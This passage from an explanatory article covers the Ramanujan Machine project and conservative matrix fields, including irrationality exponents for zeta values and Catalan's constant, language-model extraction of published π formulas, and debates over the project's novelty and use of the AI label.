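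The same method gave δ ≈ 0.09 for ζ(2) and a positive δ on the diagonal of a field for the cube root of 4, both already known to be irrational. The more interesting test was the ζ(3) field shifted by a third of a step, because its limit mixes ζ(3) with π³ and nobody knew whether that number was irrational. The best direction was no longer the diagonal, so the researchers searched for it with optimization algorithms. They found no direction with positive δ, but suggested that a higher-dimensional version of the field might have one.

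For ζ(5), the researchers had no field to search, so they took four continued fractions whose limits mix several zeta values and combined them to cancel everything except ζ(5). The resulting sequences converged to ζ(5), but δ was negative for all of them.

### Automating the search

A two-dimensional grid has few enough directions to plot on a map, but a seven-dimensional grid has far too many to check one by one, so searching it requires a way to measure progress.

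Weinbaum and colleagues conjectured that properties such as δ vary continuously with direction. If so, a small turn changes δ only slightly, so a program can improve a direction gradually. This is a big advantage over searching for continued fractions directly, where changing one coefficient usually destroys the formula. In *Unifying Structure for Ramanujan's 17 Series for 1/π*, Shalyt, Leibtag and colleagues report numerical evidence for the conjecture from scans of the fields for ζ(3) and π. In the π scan, convergence is fastest at 45 degrees, but δ is highest at about 63 degrees, probably the direction that goes up two steps for every step right.

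*A Computational Framework for Automated Discovery within Conservative Matrix Fields (CMF)*, a 2026 paper by Kasher Hitin, Shalyt and colleagues, describes a program that carries out most of the search. The program starts from a hypergeometric function and derives one matrix for each parameter. It then finds the "walls" of the grid, where a matrix has a zero determinant or an entry that requires division by zero. A path can't cross a wall, so the walls divide the grid into regions, which the group calls shards. Only shards that extend to infinity are useful, and the program uses the function's symmetries to avoid examining equivalent shards twice.

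Within each remaining shard, the program samples some directions and checks whether they converge to the target constant. PSLQ finds the integers that turn the matrix entries into approximations of that constant. The program then searches for directions with higher δ, using a broad scan or methods such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. It can also use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the direction to increase δ and relies on the continuity conjecture.

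In one of their examples, a three-dimensional field for ln 2, the direction (1, −1, 0) gives δ ≈ 0.28, the same as the continued fraction for 2/ln 2 above. The group also reports that the program has reproduced record values of δ and improved on some.

### New records from old constructions

*New Directions in Irrationality* applies this approach to nearly fifty years of work since Apéry. Mathematicians had written their constructions as integrals, series or recurrences, and the paper places them on common grids. For ζ(2), for example, the constructions of Frits Beukers in 1979 and Masayoshi Hata in 1995 start from the same point of the same five-dimensional field. Beukers's direction, (1, 1, 1; 2, 2), gives δ ≈ 0.094, while Hata's, (12, 15, 14; 30, 28), gives δ ≈ 0.217.

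The group then looked for better directions. The values below are numerical estimates.

| Constant | Best earlier δ | Group's best δ |
|---|---|---|
| ζ(2) | 0.252 | 0.278 |
| ζ(3) | 0.222 | 0.226 |
| ζ(2) + ζ(3) | −0.101 | −0.0003 |
| 1/1² − 1/2² + 1/4² − 1/5² + … | −0.475 | −0.060 |
| Catalan's constant | −0.373 | −0.275 |
| ζ(5) | −0.134 | – |

For ζ(2), the group kept the field and starting point of a 2014 construction by Wadim Zudilin but changed the direction from (−6, 8, 7, 6; 1, 2, 3) to (−11, 10, 9, 11; 2, 1, 3). They proved that δ is above 0.2757 for the new direction, which lowers the upper bound on the irrationality measure of ζ(2) to 4.62675. For ζ(3), the new upper bound is 5.4197, compared with about 13.4 from Apéry's sequence.

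The paper also proves that Aζ(3) + Bζ(4) is irrational for all rational A and B that are not both zero. The error of the approximating fractions shrinks like e^(−112.81n), while their denominators, before cancelling, grow like e^(141.45n), so the proof needs a common factor that grows faster than e^(28.64n). The paper writes the same fractions in two ways and counts the primes guaranteed to cancel in each. One version gives an exponent of at most 26.29 and the other at most 18.25, so neither is sufficient alone. Taking the better count for each prime separately gives 30.35, which is enough. The resulting δ is just above 0.015. While the paper was being prepared, Li Lai proved the same result by a different method, with a proof that a language model had generated.

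Another result covers infinitely many constants at once. The paper defines a number B(M) for each whole number M, using a variation on the series for the arctangent. Along one direction, the error shrinks roughly like M^(−3n) and the denominators grow roughly like M^(2n), apart from factors that don't depend on M. A large enough M therefore makes δ positive, and the paper proves that B(M) is irrational for every M from 7,165 upwards. An earlier general criterion required M to be above about 6 × 10¹⁴. Catalan's constant G appears in B(2) = G/2 + (π ln 2)/8, but M = 2 is far below the threshold.

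### ζ(5) and Catalan's constant

No known direction gives a positive δ for ζ(5) or Catalan's constant, but both were proved irrational in September 2026 by methods that don't require one.

Calegari, Dimitrov and Tang set a precedent by proving that 1/1² − 1/2² + 1/4² − 1/5² + … is irrational, even though its best δ in the table is also negative. They studied power series instead of individual fractions. Litt explains the idea with a simpler number, ln((3 + √5)/2)/√5. If that number were rational, three particular independent power series would all have rational coefficients with slowly growing denominators and extend to functions on a large region of the complex plane. A theorem limits how many independent series of this kind can exist. In this case the limit is 2.787, so there cannot be three, and the number must be irrational.

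Fauzan's proof for ζ(5), posted on 17 September, replaces fractions with polynomials. For each large n, it constructs a polynomial Q with whole-number coefficients and degree 37n such that

```
0 < Q(ζ(5)) < e^(−27.8n²)
```

Suppose ζ(5) = a/b. Multiplying Q(a/b) by b^(37n) clears the denominators and leaves a positive whole number. But b^(37n) grows exponentially in n, while the upper bound shrinks exponentially in n². For large n their product is below 1, which is impossible for a positive whole number.

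The polynomials are scaled Hankel determinants. A Hankel determinant is the determinant of a square matrix in which each entry depends only on the sum of its row and column numbers. It combines many approximations into one quantity, which can be extremely small even when no single approximation is good enough. The hard parts of the proof are showing that the determinants are never zero and controlling the size of their coefficients.

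Fauzan's argument also shows that the irrationality measure of ζ(5) is at most 260. Within a month, Niedbala Giraudin (2026), in *A new upper bound for the irrationality exponent of ζ(5)*, reduced this bound to 171, which is still far above the bound of 5.4197 for ζ(3).

Sun's argument that Catalan's constant is irrational has a gap as written, so the result depends on OpenAI's proof of 24 September. *New Directions in Irrationality* describes its approach as related to the determinant methods and counts the constant's irrationality as proved.

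The preprint is in the public repository that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* and found that it covered 372 problems, 42% of which had a complete proof in Lean. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

As of early December 2026, both constants that the Technion group had hoped to prove irrational now have proofs, and neither proof came from a matrix field. The determinant method has already led to a broader result. *Many more odd zeta values are irrational* (Fischler, Lai and colleagues, 2026) combines it with older techniques to show that, for large odd s, at least 2.78·√(s·ln ln s/ln s) of the numbers ζ(3), ζ(5), …, ζ(s) are irrational. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, produced the initial proof, which the four authors then checked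 and simplified. The theorem does not identify which of the values are irrational.

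## Collecting published formulas and showing they are related

Elimelech and colleagues built their fields from formulas their own search had produced, so it was unclear whether formulas from other people's papers would fit. To find out, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues scanned 455,050 papers for *From Euler to AI* (2025) and collected 385 formulas for π. They linked 360 of these (94%) to at least one other formula in the collection and placed 166 (43%) in a single conservative matrix field. The preprint's November 2025 version and the abstract in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, give the same totals.

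### From papers to working code

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers downloaded | 455,050 |
| Expressions that GPT-4o mini accepted as series or continued fractions for π | 3,367 |
| Expressions left after a second check by GPT-4o | 1,656 |
| Candidates for the numerical check | 660 |
| Formulas that passed | 385, from 140 papers |
| Different recurrences behind them | 153 |

The papers came from nine subject areas of the preprint server arXiv, including number theory, combinatorics and machine learning. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians find one pi formula to rule them all*, Tomer Raz, then a master's student, ran his laptop around the clock for six weeks to download them. A text filter picked out equations that had π beside the equals sign and contained a series, a sum of fractions or a nested fraction. It dropped any equation that contained a square root, a logarithm,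 a trigonometric function or a power of π. This excluded some valid formulas, such as Ramanujan's best-known series for 1/π, which begins with the factor 2√2/9801.

Two OpenAI language models processed the expressions. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, classified each expression as a formula for π or not. GPT-4o rechecked the accepted ones and translated them into SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For the Ramanujan Machine's fraction 3 + (1·3)/(5 + (2·4)/(7 + …)), it correctly inferred a(n) = 2n + 3 and b(n) = n(n+2) from the printed numbers. If the code failed to run, the program sent the error message back to the model for up to three more attempts. A run on 847 formulas needed only 16 such corrections. The whole analysis cost less than $50 in model fees.

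Raz and colleagues compared three models at the translation step:

| Model | Correct formulas | Code that didn't run | Wrong expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 289 (97.6%) | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 266 (89.9%) | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 206 (69.6%) | 70 | 20 |

The reference list for this comparison combined the valid formulas that the three models found. A formula that all three missed doesn't count as an error, so the true share recovered could be lower than 97.6%.

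GPT-4o was much less reliable at identifying what a formula equals, because papers often print π in the middle of an equation and leave the reader to isolate the series. The program therefore ignored the printed value, evaluated each expression numerically, and used PSLQ to look for a relation between the result and π.

This check also caught mistakes in the papers themselves. One gave 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + … as π/6 instead of π²/6. Other rejected expressions were correct but computed something else, such as Catalan's constant divided by π. The paper's counts for this stage are slightly inconsistent. Removing 147 unsuitable formulas from 660 candidates would leave 513, not the 535 reported. The next subtraction is correct, since 150 of the 535 failed the check, leaving 385.

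The figure of 385 also overstates the number of different formulas. The tables list the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … at least ten times, with a different letter for the index or a different starting point. The next step removed these duplicates.

### Reducing each formula to a recurrence

To compare a series with a continued fraction, the program had to put both in the same form. It computed the first 200 partial sums of each series, then used Guess, a tool from the Research Institute for Symbolic Computation in Austria, to look for a recurrence with polynomial coefficients that fit the numbers. Other software reduced this recurrence to the shortest possible one. A recurrence in which each new term depends on the previous two is equivalent to a polynomial continued fraction, and 149 of the 153 recurrences had this form.

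A recurrence fitted to 200 numbers could fail at the next one, so the program tested each recurrence by substituting the original formula at 30 random points and requiring agreement to ten decimal places. In a separate trial on 100 formulas, Guess never returned a wrong recurrence, even when given only ten terms, and with too few terms it usually found nothing.

### When two formulas are equivalent

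Sharing a limit isn't enough to make two formulas equivalent, since every formula in the collection leads to π. The test looks for a fixed rule that turns each approximation from one formula into an approximation from the other. Two series for ζ(3) show the idea:

```
ζ(3)       = 1/1³ + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …
5/4 − ζ(3) = 1/(2³·3) + 1/(3³·8) + 1/(4³·15) + …
```

The terms of the second series, which Ernst Kummer published in 1837, are 1/(n³(n²−1)). Each term equals 1/(n(n²−1)) − 1/n³, and the numbers 1/(n(n²−1)) have a simple running total. So if S(N) and T(N) are the sums of the two series up to n = N, then

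```
T(N) = 5/4 − 1/(2N(N+1)) − S(N)
```

For N = 2, both sides are 1/24. The same rule holds for every N, so a proof that either series has its stated limit also proves the limit of the other.

For two continued fractions, let A(n) and B(n) be their step matrices. The fractions are equivalent if there is a matrix U(n), with polynomial entries, such that

```
A(n) · U(n+1) = U(n) · B(n)
```

for every n, apart from a common factor that may also depend on n. The paper calls this coboundary equivalence. It is the conservative condition on a grid with only two rows, where A and B are the steps along the rows and U is the step from one row to the other. Applying the condition repeatedly moves U past any number of steps:

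```
A(1)·A(2)·…·A(n) · U(n+1) = U(1) · B(1)·B(2)·…·B(n)
```

If both fractions converge, the single matrix U(1) turns the limit of the second into the limit of the first.

U is hard to solve for directly because its entries and the common factors are all unknown polynomials, and they multiply each other in the condition. The group's algorithm, UMAPS, instead calculates U(1), U(2), U(3) and so on as matrices of numbers, then looks for polynomials that fit them.

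### A worked case

Carl Friedrich Gauss published the formula in the running example, with a(n) = 2n + 1 and b(n) = n², in 1813. The Ramanujan Machine's formula, with a(n) = 2n + 3 and b(n) = n(n+2), appeared about two centuries later. Raz and colleagues list the two among the pairs their system proved equivalent.

PSLQ identifies the limits as 4/π and 4/(π − 2). The products of step matrices leave out the leading terms a(0), which are 1 and 3, so the relevant limits are (4 − π)/π and (10 − 3π)/(π − 2). The matrix U(1) has to map the second of these to the first. Matching the coefficients of π gives U(1) up to a constant factor, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 5). This matrix sends x to (x + 1)/(x + 5), which equals (4 − π)/π when x = (10 − 3π)/(π − 2).

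Each later matrix follows from the one before, because U(n+1) must be the inverse of A(n) multiplied by U(n)·B(n):

```
U(1) = [ 1  1 ]     U(2) = [ 2  4 ]     U(3) = [ 3   9 ]
       [ 1  5 ]            [ 1  8 ]            [ 1  11 ]
```

Here the pattern is easy to see. The top row is n and n², and the bottom row is 1 and 3n + 2. In general, the algorithm knows each matrix only up to a factor, so it divides by one of the entries and fits quotients of polynomials to the rest by exact arithmetic. The last step is to put the guess back into the condition:

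```
[ 0   n²  ]   [ n+1  (n+1)² ]   [  n²     n²(3n+5)    ]
[ 1  2n+1 ] · [  1    3n+5  ] = [ 3n+2  7n² + 15n + 6 ]

[ n    n²  ]   [ 0  n(n+2) ]   [  n²     n²(3n+5)    ]
[ 1   3n+2 ] · [ 1   2n+3  ] = [ 3n+2  7n² + 15n + 6 ]
```

The two products agree for every n, so the formulas are equivalent. If v is the limit of Gauss's fraction and w is the limit of the machine's, then v = 2w/(w + 2). The algorithm used the conjectured limits to find U(1), but the final check doesn't involve π, so a matrix that passed it would prove the relation even if PSLQ had misidentified a limit.

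Most cases are too large to do by hand. For example, one of Ramanujan's series from 1914 is equivalent to a series Zhi-Wei Sun published in 2020. The entries of the matrix connecting them have degree up to 10, and some of their coefficients have 28 digits.

### Choosing which pairs to test

A matrix of polynomials can't change an exponential rate of growth, so equivalent formulas have the same irrationality exponent δ. The program therefore ran the algorithm only on pairs of formulas with nearly equal measured values of δ. This made the whole process about 20 times faster, and a run without the restriction found no additional links.

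Speeds of convergence need more care, because one formula may take two steps for every step of another. An example is

```
π = Σ (−1/4)^n · ( 2/(4n+1) + 2/(4n+2) + 1/(4n+3) )
```

summed from n = 0. Adding its terms in pairs gives another published series for π, with powers of 1/16, which has twice the convergence rate. The program measures both rates, and if their ratio is close to a simple fraction it combines steps, or "folds" the recurrences, before it looks for U. For slowly converging formulas the measured rate is zero and gives no hint, so the program tries three possible foldings in turn.

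For comparison, the researchers gave ten pairs of equivalent formulas to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. GPT-4o recognized one pair as equivalent and correctly proved two, while Gemini recognized eight and proved five. The recognition scores are hard to interpret because all the pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered yes would have scored ten. The proofs are more informative. Gemini proved the equivalence of several pairs of related series, but neither model could prove that Ramanujan's series was equivalent to Sun's.

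Both models are now old. The group set harder problems in its Ramanujan Challenge of July 2026, and Sorani and colleagues report that the leading models at the time solved none of them from a single prompt. Many people who submitted entries over the following weeks solved some.

### One field for π

The field in the 2025 paper has three dimensions. Its matrices come from Gauss's hypergeometric function, which has three parameters and a variable, here fixed at 1/2. A step in each direction raises a different parameter by 1. Some matrix entries are quotients of polynomials, so the 2025 paper widens the PNAS paper's definition, which allowed only polynomials.

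The researchers generated walks in every direction with components from −3 to 3, starting from 27 neighbouring points, and obtained 1,693 different recurrences. To place a published formula in the field, the program looked for a matrix U connecting its recurrence to one of these. The running example matches the direction (1, 1, 2). The eigenvalues for one step in that direction are 24 + 16√2 and 24 − 16√2, so each step shrinks the error by a factor of about 34. This is the square of the running example's factor, 5.83, because one step in the field corresponds to two steps of the continued fraction.

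| | Of 385 formulas | Of 153 recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| In the π field | 166 (43%) | 81 (53%) |
| Linked to another formula, but not placed in the field | 194 (50%) | 55 (36%) |
| No link found | 25 (6%) | 17 (11%) |

The first figure is a share of the formulas that this search collected, although Scientific American describes it as 43% of all known π formulas. The share of recurrences is a better measure because it counts each repeated formula once, but it still depends on the choice of sources. The authors added tables of formulas from two earlier Ramanujan Machine papers by hand, and 27 of the 81 recurrences in the field came only from the group's own work. Without those 27, the share would be 54 out of 126, or 43%.

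Formulas can belong to the same field without being equivalent. Parallel walks that start a whole number of steps apart are equivalent, and U is the matrix for the path between their starting points. Walks in different directions usually differ in δ, and then no such matrix can connect them.

The method also works for other constants. A field for e contains all 15 of the formulas for e in the group's 2021 *Nature* paper, including the one for (e + 1)/(e − 1), which the distributed search would have missed. The program also linked pairs of formulas for ζ(3) and for Catalan's constant, but the group did not systematically collect formulas for either.

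### Which steps are proofs

The final check on U is exact, so a match proves that two recurrences are equivalent or that a recurrence belongs to the field. The measurements of δ and convergence rates only help to choose what to test, so an error in them could hide a link but not create a false one.

The program tests numerically whether a published series satisfies its recurrence but doesn't prove it, because substituting a complicated series into the recurrence doesn't always give an expression that software can simplify. For the series, the claim of proved relations between 94% of the formulas therefore depends on unproved recurrences with very strong numerical support. This limitation doesn't apply to formulas already written as polynomial continued fractions.

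Showing that formulas are equivalent doesn't prove that any of them gives π. But proving one formula in a group of equivalent ones proves the rest, and many groups contain a classical result that is already proved.

The field can also be used to prove that a limit is an expression in π. For the direction (1, 1, 2), the team showed that the values of Gauss's function along the walk grow no faster than powers of the smaller eigenvalue, about 1.37, rather than the larger one, about 46.6. The limit must therefore be a ratio of two neighbouring values of the function, which is always an expression in π at the starting points they used. They worked out the same comparison for a range of directions and described how to treat the rest. Scientific American still listed as an open question whether every formula from the field gives π, although every one the team had tried did.

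### What stayed outside the field

Four of the 153 recurrences can't fit in the π field, which has 2×2 matrices. Each new term in these four depends on the previous three instead of two, so they need 3×3 matrices. They come from series whose terms are themselves sums.

The symmetric square is a standard way to turn a 2×2 matrix into a 3×3 one. If the 2×2 matrix acts on a pair of numbers u and v, its symmetric square acts in the corresponding way on u², uv and v². *Order-3 pi-formulas, Apery-like kernels, and Clausen functoriality for Conservative Matrix Fields* (2026) applies this construction to matrix fields. The symmetric square of a product is the product of the symmetric squares, so the larger matrices are still path-independent.

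Other formulas may belong to the field in directions that the program never tried, so the Ramanujan Machine says on its website that the field contains "at least 43%" of the formulas. Raz and colleagues expected longer walks and larger fields to capture more of them.

A more thorough search for U seems less promising. The matrices the program found have entries of degree at most 14, and the authors found no more links when they extended the search to cover all matrices of degree up to 59. After the paper's acceptance, Jakob Obrovsky, of the institute that developed Guess, proposed a stronger algorithm for the same task.

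### Ramanujan's 17 series for 1/π

Ramanujan's 1914 paper contains 17 series for 1/π. The program had linked one of them to Sun's series but could not place either series in the π field. In 2026, four members of the group reported that all 17 fit a common template for matrix fields. In *Human-AI Hybrid Mathematical Discovery Workflow*, Shalyt, Leibtag and colleagues describe the result as a new, elementary proof, obtained by people working with a language-model agent.

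The series that the 2025 program had linked to Sun's is

```
4/π = Σ (−1)^k · t(k) · (1123 + 21460k) / 882^(2k+1),   from k = 0
```

where t(0) = 1 and each later t is the one before multiplied by

```
(k + 1/2)(k + 1/4)(k + 3/4) / (k+1)³
```

The first term alone, 1123/882, differs from 4/π by about three millionths, and each further term adds nearly six correct digits.

According to the slides from Shalyt and colleagues' talk, the researchers began with a hunch that the terms looked like those of a ₃F₂, a hypergeometric series with three upper parameters and two lower ones. They asked a language model, whose answer was "Correct, but useless…". They then built an agent with project-specific instructions to check results to more than 100 digits, test each hypothesis on several meaningfully different cases, and say explicitly when something was conjectured but not proved.

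The agent used the group's software to search fields based on ₃F₂ functions and selected the best candidates. The researchers plotted these and saw that some had the right limit but the wrong δ, so they could not be Ramanujan's formulas. They added this test to the agent's automatic checks. They also noticed that the original hunch was flawed because the remainder after n terms is not a ₃F₂ series, even though the whole sum is.

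A short calculation shows why. Suppose the sum starts at k = n instead of k = 0, and write k = n + j. Leaving aside the factor 1123 + 21460k, the ratio between neighbouring terms is now

```
(j+n+1/2)(j+n+1/4)(j+n+3/4) / (j+n+1)³
```

times a constant. The standard form of a hypergeometric series requires a factor j + 1 in the denominator. When n = 0, one of the three factors there already supplies it. For larger n it is missing, so one has to multiply both top and bottom by j + 1. That leaves four factors above and three below, besides the standard one, which makes the remainder a ₄F₃ series.

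The same calculation gives the route through the grid. In this case, the seven parameters of the ₄F₃ function start at (1, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4; 1, 1, 1). Each time n increases by 1, the first parameter stays the same and the other six increase by 1, so the walk follows the direction (0, 1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1). The remainder has the same role here as the integral did in the field for e. It shrinks towards zero along the walk, and subtracting it from the full sum gives the partial sum.

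Once the researchers had identified the right type of function and one formula had worked, the agent extended the method to all 17. According to the slides, every series follows that same direction. The three fractional parameters and the two numbers that set the starting values differ between series. The constant that multiplies each ratio also varies. Because steps through the grid don't change this constant, the 17 series don't all lie in one grid, although they share a template.

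The argument about the remainder works for any series of this shape, whatever its sum. It puts Ramanujan's series into matrix fields, but on its own it doesn't explain why numbers such as 1123, 21460 and 882 lead to 1/π.

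## Judging what the computer contributed

News reports credited AI with the Technion group's discoveries, while some mathematicians doubted that the group had discovered much at all. Such disagreements are easier to settle in pieces. Five questions help with any claim that a computer aided a discovery:

- Who chose the problem? This includes choosing what kind of object to search for and where to look.
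- Who found the pattern? A program may only produce the data in which a person then notices something.
- Who proved it, if anyone has?
- Was it new? A formula can be missing from the literature and still be a special case of a known theorem.
- Did it lead anywhere, preferably for people outside the original team?

### The PNAS paper

People made every choice about what to search. The group decided to work on constants, chose to look for polynomial continued fractions, and narrowed the search for ζ(5) from about 3 × 10²² candidates to a family with four adjustable numbers. The volunteers' computers then tested far more candidates than any person could have.

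People also found the patterns, though in data that only a computer could have produced. Elimelech and colleagues identified factorial reduction by analysing the formulas from their earlier searches, and they say they owe the conservative matrix field exclusively to that dataset.

*Peer Review File* (2021) suggests that the idea needed less computing than that. It contains the referees' reports on the group's 2021 *Nature* paper and the group's replies. In one reply the group explains that its formulas for Catalan's constant belong to an infinite family connected by "a lattice structure of path-invariant matrices". The group found those formulas by matching digits on ordinary personal computers, and it had a lattice of this kind before the volunteer search went online in October 2021. The larger dataset supplied the family for ζ(3) and others like it, which allowed the group to develop a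 general method from one lattice.

In the same reply, the group credits Bill Gosper with using path-invariant matrices first, for other applications. It therefore knew of his work more than two years before it posted the 2023 preprint, which doesn't cite him. The abstract published later describes the structure as previously unknown. The group has a better claim to novelty for what it did with the grids, such as comparing directions for irrationality proofs and using fractional shifts to link constants.

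The search program proves nothing. The proofs that exist came from the team, from outside mathematicians and from standard computer algebra.

The paper led to further results, mostly by the group itself. Matrix fields produced the 2026 theorem that Aζ(3) + Bζ(4) is irrational, better bounds for ζ(2) and ζ(3), and a common grid for many π formulas. They did not produce the irrationality proofs for ζ(5) and Catalan's constant that the group had hoped for.

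### Is "AI" the right word?

The volunteers' program is artificial intelligence in the older sense of the term, because it uses a rule of thumb to narrow an enormous search. Researchers have counted heuristic search as artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was mostly a very fast search with hand-tuned rules.

The program does not learn from data, unlike the models that most people who read about AI in 2024 would have pictured. It applies the same test to its billionth candidate as to its first. The Ramanujan Machine's website lists four algorithms: digit matching, gradient descent, the Berlekamp–Massey method and the search for factorial reduction. Gradient descent comes closest to machine learning, because people also use it to train neural networks, but here it adjusts the coefficients of one formula and retains nothing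 that would help with the next.

The AI label mostly comes from outside the text of the PNAS paper. The title and the preprint's abstract refer to algorithms and experimental mathematics, and neither mentions AI. But the group chose AI as the preprint's main subject category, and it had filed the 2019 preprint by Raayoni and colleagues under machine learning. When the *Nature* version of that earlier work appeared, the announcement began "Using AI and computer automation".

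Doron Zeilberger, a Rutgers University mathematician who has long championed computer-generated mathematics, also disliked the AI label. In *Opinion 180*, Zeilberger (2021) wrote that the *Nature* paper was "officially" AI but really "math at its best", specifically experimental mathematics.

That description is also more informative than calling the search AI. Running the program for longer would produce more continued fractions, which someone would still have to study, whereas the AI label suggests that a model had the idea of the matrix field and that more computing would produce more ideas like it. The label suits the group's later work better. In 2025 the group used language models to collect published formulas for π, and in 2026 a language-model agent helped it fit Ramanujan's 17 series into matrix fields.

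### The dispute over novelty

The harshest criticism came on 17 July 2019, less than three weeks after the first preprint, when the number theorist Frank Calegari called the Ramanujan Machine "an intellectual fraud" in the title of a blog post. He later worked on the same kind of problem in his 2024 irrationality proof with Dimitrov and Tang.

Zeilberger's defence quotes the phrase without naming the critic, and sums up the objection as "nothing new" and "it all follows from Gauss and Euler". He answered with a joke about a man who doesn't think his chess-playing dog is a genius, because he beats it most of the time. Zeilberger finds it remarkable that a machine with no prior knowledge can rediscover what took Euler and Gauss some effort. He added that the critic had picked one formula labelled "unproved" and proved it, but that the proof was "far from trivial".

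One of the *Nature* referees made the novelty objection in more detail. The manuscript labelled many formulas "new and proven", but the proof was often "a mere specialization of Gauss's continued fraction", which the referee didn't think should count as a new result. The group agreed that many of its π formulas were easy to prove once found, but said it had submitted to *Nature* because of its results for ζ(3), π² and Catalan's constant. To its knowledge, these were not special cases of any identity already written down. It also clarified its labels, counting a formula as new until someone found an equivalent in the literature.

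Later work has favoured the critics on the individual formulas. By the group's account, the simpler ones had proposed proofs within weeks or months. A single theorem by Yamamoto covers 31 of the harder ones. *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* traced many of the project's relations to one algebraic observation. In *On Catalan Constant Continued Fractions*, Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2022) showed how to generate infinitely many more formulas for Catalan's constant, although they didn't offer them as theorems. Wang's four-page paper from January 2026, *A Formal Proof of a Continued Fraction Conjecture for π*, offers a proof of another formula.

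Yamamoto needed an argument with differential equations that nobody had written down before, so the claim that "it all follows from Gauss and Euler" was an overstatement. Even so, a formula that belongs to an infinite family with a common proof is a smaller discovery than it looked in 2019.

The same referee thought the search space was so small that trying everything worked quite well, unlike in most of mathematics. The group replied that continued fractions cover a very wide range of functions, and that the program could also search other kinds of formula. The program's running times somewhat support the referee's view. On a computer with two cores and 8 GB of memory, building a table of 10⁸ expressions took about ten minutes, and the longest search took about four days. The later search for ζ(5) confirmed that the referee had found a real limit of the method, because people had to supply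 the shape of the polynomials.

A third complaint was that the work made no concrete contribution. The referee suggested looking for more efficient ways to compute constants, which led the group to continued fractions for Catalan's constant that beat two records, one for computing speed and one for approximation quality. The best earlier values of the irrationality exponent δ, which measures approximation quality, were about −0.476 (proven) and −0.446 (conjectured), and the new value was about −0.433. Some of the record formulas have polynomials of degree above 20 and coefficients of more than 30 digits. The group found them by moving around the lattice of path-invariant matrices, apparently its first use of such a lattice for this purpose.

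By 2026 the Ramanujan Machine's best δ for Catalan's constant was −0.275, which was an improvement but did not prove the constant irrational. When a critic saw no insight in the conjectures, Zeilberger replied that they gave "meta insight" into a new way of doing mathematics. The theorem about Aζ(3) + Bζ(4), which did not come until 2026, is a more conventional answer to that criticism.

The project's publicity also drew criticism. In a Lean community chat that Selsam (2021) started, the mathematician Johan Commelin found the project interesting but wrote that its authors had caused bad blood by "completely overhyping their results". He worried that such episodes damage mathematicians' opinion of other attempts to use AI in research. George Andrews, an expert on Ramanujan's mathematics, called some of the machine's results amazing and difficult to prove, but he didn't think they were of Ramanujan's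 calibre and suggested that the name might be "over the top". Zeilberger disagreed, since Ramanujan also produced conjectures and left most of the proofs to others.

The group told the referee that its first manuscript was about the concept of automated conjecturing and was not written to emphasize particular contributions to mathematics. On its website, the group now asks anyone who recognizes a formula to get in touch so that the original discoverer gets the credit. Commelin's criticism has held up better than Calegari's. The 2024 abstract's claim to have found a previously unknown structure is the same kind of overstatement.

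### Three other ways of working

Murmurations are a pattern in elliptic curves that researchers discovered in 2022 with some help from machine learning. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. For each prime p, one can count its solutions modulo p and record how far the count differs from the expected number. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained classifiers that used these differences to predict a curve's rank, a measure of how many rational solutions it has. Together with Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, they averaged the differences over thousands of curves. For curves whose conductor, a standard measure of complexity, lay between 7,500 and 10,000, the averages rose and fell in waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 were nearly mirror images. Convolutional neural networks can detect the same pattern, but people first saw it in a plot of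 plain averages. In 2023, Nina Zubrilina proved a version for modular forms, a related family of objects. The classifiers' success was evidence that there was a pattern to look for, and the Technion search never provides evidence of that kind.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write and rewrite short programs, scores what each program produces, and builds on the best ones. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported trying it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. An earlier run had arranged 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. This approach needs a score that rises as the answer improves, which digit matching doesn't provide. The group's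 newer searches look for the best direction in a matrix field and can use the exponent δ as such a score, so they resemble AlphaEvolve more than they resemble the PNAS search.

Other systems start from a statement and look for a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write proofs in Lean. The system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. It also settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic version that only alternated between writing and checking proofs solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest. A month later, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set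 of unpublished research problems. That score was soon out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a version in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Sorani and colleagues cite it among the "incredible results" of AI-assisted mathematics.

In this third approach, the machine proves conjectures, which the Ramanujan Machine produces but leaves others to prove. The two therefore fit together naturally, and the group arranged a test in the summer of 2026.

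### The Ramanujan Challenge

The group published ten problems on 1 July 2026 and accepted solutions for a month. It kept its own solutions to eight of them encrypted so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. The other two were open conjectures.

For some of the constants, nobody knows a simpler formula. One example is π + e, which has a recurrence in which each term depends on the previous four. The last of the eight problems is to prove that certain products of 4×4 matrices lead to √10005/π. The matrices contain the number 151,931,373,056,001, which is 53,360³ + 1. Multiplying 53,360 by 12 gives 640,320, the number in the Chudnovsky brothers' series for 1/π, which programmers use for record calculations of π's digits, so anyone who noticed the connection would have had a good start on the proof.

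The Ramanujan Machine set rules to keep the checking manageable. Every entry needed a human-readable derivation and the source files for any code it relied on. Entrants could use existing mathematical software only if it had been public before 1 July. They could write new code, with or without AI, but the organizers wouldn't take its output on trust. Entrants could not use hidden remote services. A public log recorded each submission's time and SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

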